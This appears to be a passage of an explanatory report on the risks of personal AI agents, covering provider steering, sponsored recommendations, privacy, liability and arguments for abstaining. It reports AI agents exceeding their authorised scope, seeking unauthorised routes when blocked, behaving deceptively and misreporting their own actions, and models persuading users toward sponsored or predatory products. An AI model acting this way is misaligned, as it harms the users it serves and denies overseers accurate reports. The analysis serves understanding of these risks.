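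The test was realistic in one respect, because a personal agent also has access to the open internet. It may also be signed in to its user's mail and bank. Filters that look for hacking would do little to stop it from cancelling the wrong booking, since that doesn't resemble an attack. The incident is good evidence that a capable agent may look for an unauthorised way to do a task when the authorised way seems blocked, but it is weak evidence that a shopping agent will invent false identities.

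### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are more relevant to consumers, because the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. It shelved the release in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

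The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off between staying within limits and pushing through obstacles. An agent that stops when the first booking site fails is annoying, but a more persistent one might open an account with another site and store the person's card there.

An agent can also report its work inaccurately, and a person who delegates an errand often relies on that report to learn what happened. The harness can keep its own log of tool calls, but somebody has to compare that log with the agent's account.

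The press reports give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was. OpenAI paused the release before any customer received the model, which suggests that its pre-release checks can work. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Newer models have become much harder to hijack, but these results give no reason to assume that they also follow their instructions more strictly.

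### What the provider can see and influence

An agent that does exactly what its provider intended may still not serve its user. The provider of a cloud agent receives the text of the mail and web pages that its model reads. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, warned in December 2025 that AI browsers often send their providers the current page, browsing history and open tabs (Awogbemila, *Security Experts Issue Urgent Warning To Block All AI Browsers ASAP*). Many also keep usage data by default, Gartner analyst Dennis Xu writes in *Why organisations must block AI browsers* (Computer Weekly).

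The provider can also influence what the person does, because it writes the agent's standing instructions and chooses its tools. When the agent books the train on Friday, the provider could send it to a booking site that pays commission, have it list a more expensive train first or have it suggest travel insurance as the next step. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that a response can be accurate and balanced and still steer someone towards an action that benefits an advertiser.

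A provider could even influence the person's choice through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility with simulated shoppers. For example, an agent that asks whether the person wants a quiet carriage, but not whether they mind changing trains, has already favoured some tickets over others.

Steering is hardest to notice when the agent leaves something out. Suppose a rival railway emails the person a discount and the agent files it among the newsletters. The agent may have judged correctly that the person doesn't care, or its provider may have a deal with the other railway. Under full mediation, the person would probably never find out.

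An agent can also protect its user from advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes work by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored". But the agents favoured products that the platform endorsed, so a platform could influence them by awarding badges instead of selling advertisements.

### Tests of steered purchases

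The best evidence on people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a Kindle title using either a search page or a chat agent. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
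|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first in the chat made little difference compared with search, but telling the model to persuade people made a large difference. The effects were similar for all five models tested. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect, which is a bad sign for rules that rely on disclosure.

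The experiment doesn't show that people ended up worse off. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. The share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups after participants learned about the sponsorship. People may resist persuasion more when they are spending their own money on something expensive. But participants still made the final choice themselves, so the experiment didn't test agents that buy on their own and don't have to persuade anyone.

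*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in ten open models and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A short request from the user cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI ones, but this helps only people who know to make the request. When the user was in financial distress, the open models promoted a predatory product in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The two OpenAI models are very old, so current ones may behave differently.

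These experiments show what providers could do, but they don't measure what providers do now. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research in this area uses researcher-written questions and direct access to models instead of consumer products. Few commercial examples are documented. Perplexity showed sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out, and Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations. The ClawHub skill that made agents recommend products through paid links was a real case of steering, but the skill's publisher was responsible, not the agent's provider.

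### Cloud, local or confidential

A person can limit what the provider sees by choosing where the agent runs. Confidential computing falls between a cloud agent and a fully local one. A special processor in the provider's data centre keeps the agent's memory encrypted, so the people who operate the machine can't read it. The person's device first requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it has loaded. The device sends data only if that program matches a version that outsiders can inspect.

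| Where the model runs | Whom the person must trust with their data | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary servers | The provider, its staff and anyone who can compel it to hand over data | Privacy from the provider |
| Provider's servers, harness at home | The model provider, for whatever text the model reads | Some convenience, and much of the same privacy |
| Confidential hardware | The chip's maker and whoever checks the published program | Some of the provider's ability to investigate faults and attacks |
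| The person's own computer | The makers of the software, and the person's own upkeep | The abilities of the largest models |

In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from confidential hardware with an attack called TEE.fail, which uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest operator.

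Hiding the data from the provider also makes some defences harder. A provider that can't read its users' mail can't notice the same hostile text arriving in thousands of accounts. The bank and the booking site still receive whatever the agent sends them, even if the provider can't read it.

None of these arrangements ensures that an agent acts in its owner's interest. A program on confidential hardware can keep the owner's mail private and still rank sponsored trains first, and a local model may have learned in training to favor certain brands. But the owner of a local agent can change its standing instructions and read its complete log, which makes some kinds of steering easier to find. Few people will make these checks, but an expert could make them once and publish the result.

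### The loyalty that human agents owe

A human agent, such as someone hired to buy a house for a client, owes the client a duty of loyalty. The agent must act for the client's benefit, and can't take a secret payment from the seller or work for both sides without the client's informed consent. The agent must also stay within the authority the client gave them.

Software can't owe anyone a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put another's interests first, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. The agent's provider could owe one, but selling a subscription doesn't normally make a software company a fiduciary. The W3C's draft on web user agents sets out similar duties, but nobody can enforce them.

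In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. Such duties could stop a personal agent's provider from accepting a railway's money to favour its trains, or from using the person's mail against them.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that a company that depends on targeted advertising could be loyal to its users while its directors owed duties to shareholders. This objection is weaker for an agent that people pay for, because the provider can earn money from subscriptions without selling influence. A loyalty rule would also have to do more than require consent. If people respond to labels as they did in the ebook experiment, a provider could disclose its sponsors and still steer its users.

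Existing law forbids only the worst conduct. Clubic's *La cheffe de Signal refuse de parler aux chatbots* mentions that the European Union's AI Act has banned deliberately manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions since February 2025. The ban applies only when the techniques cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that nudges someone towards a slightly more expensive ticket.

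### Who pays for a mistaken purchase or message?

If the agent books the wrong train, the person will probably have to pay the railway. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a shop's automated system, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own software. European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover train tickets.

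The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's agent as the user's tool supports the same conclusion, although the ruling did not decide who pays for a bad order.

US law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not if the consumer gave account access to the person who made the transfer. It is unclear how this exception applies to software. A bank could argue that a customer who signed their agent in authorised every payment it made, and the customer could reply that they authorised only a single payment to a plumber.

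For messages, the nearest well-known case is from 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court might be more lenient towards a consumer, who didn't design the agent and can't test it, but "the agent wrote it" is unlikely to be a complete defence if a message promises money or defames a colleague.

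A person who tries to recover the loss from the provider would usually have to show that the provider broke its contract or was careless, and the contract may limit what it owes. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so they might help someone whose agent deleted their family photographs, but not someone who overpaid for a ticket. The person may also need the provider's logs to prove what they asked the agent to do.

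### The case for abstaining

Because of these problems, some experts advise against using agents at all, at least for now. In December 2025, Gartner told companies that their security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025). Attackers were only part of the reason. In Computer Weekly, Xu adds that an agent might book the wrong flight, or that employees might have it complete their compulsory training.

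Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn this advice. The Japanese version of Xu's article, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (2026), dates his text to January and recommends blocking AI browsers until they are safer, then trying them on a small scale. Gartner's later recommendations, in IT-Online's *Top five actions CISOs should be taking now* (2026), don't mention AI browsers. Gartner advises companies to treat advanced AI as an insider risk and to govern agents by what they can do rather than how intelligent they are. In a Gartner survey of 297 security leaders, 54% worked for organisations that had no defined way to limit agents' access or relied on access rules made for people.

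The original ban has also become harder to apply now that ordinary browsers such as Chrome include agents. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile from the start because the technology had already spread through companies. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 argued that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess each service. A private person, unlike a company, can simply leave the feature off but has no security department to assess it.

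Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, makes a broader objection. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that an agent's access to someone's Signal messages "nullifies our reason for being". Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but an agent on either phone can read it before encryption or after decryption. In June 2026, she said that an assistant doing the Christmas shopping by following a family's group chat would need access to her credit card, browser, calendar and Signal messages, among other things. She called this "a kind of a backdoor", according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

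Her argument is strongest for agents built into the operating system. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* reports her concern that such agents break the barrier that separates apps from the operating system and lets Signal guarantee privacy. Her argument also applies to people who never chose an agent. If one member of a family lets an agent read the group chat, the agent's provider may receive everyone's messages. The argument is weaker against an agent that can open only a railway's website.

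### The fraud people already face

Refusing an agent also carries risk. Someone who has never used one can still receive a false invoice from the plumber's hacked account, and may pay it at the end of a long day without checking the account number. In the tests described earlier, good models recognised most scams when asked to look for them. People who are ill, isolated or unused to computers might benefit most from a second reader, and they may have nobody else to ask. According to Nolan, Meta makes a similar argument, presenting scam detection as a way its AI tools make people safer. Meta also says that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it.

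This is a good argument for a filter, but a weaker one for letting the same software pay bills. Chrome's scam warnings work without access to anyone's bank account. A person can accept protection from fraud and still refuse an agent that acts for them, as long as the two come separately. But Whittaker expects Apple, Google and Microsoft to build agents so deeply into their operating systems that people can no longer avoid them, according to Punto Informatico's *I chatbot non sono amici e gli agenti AI sono backdoor*.
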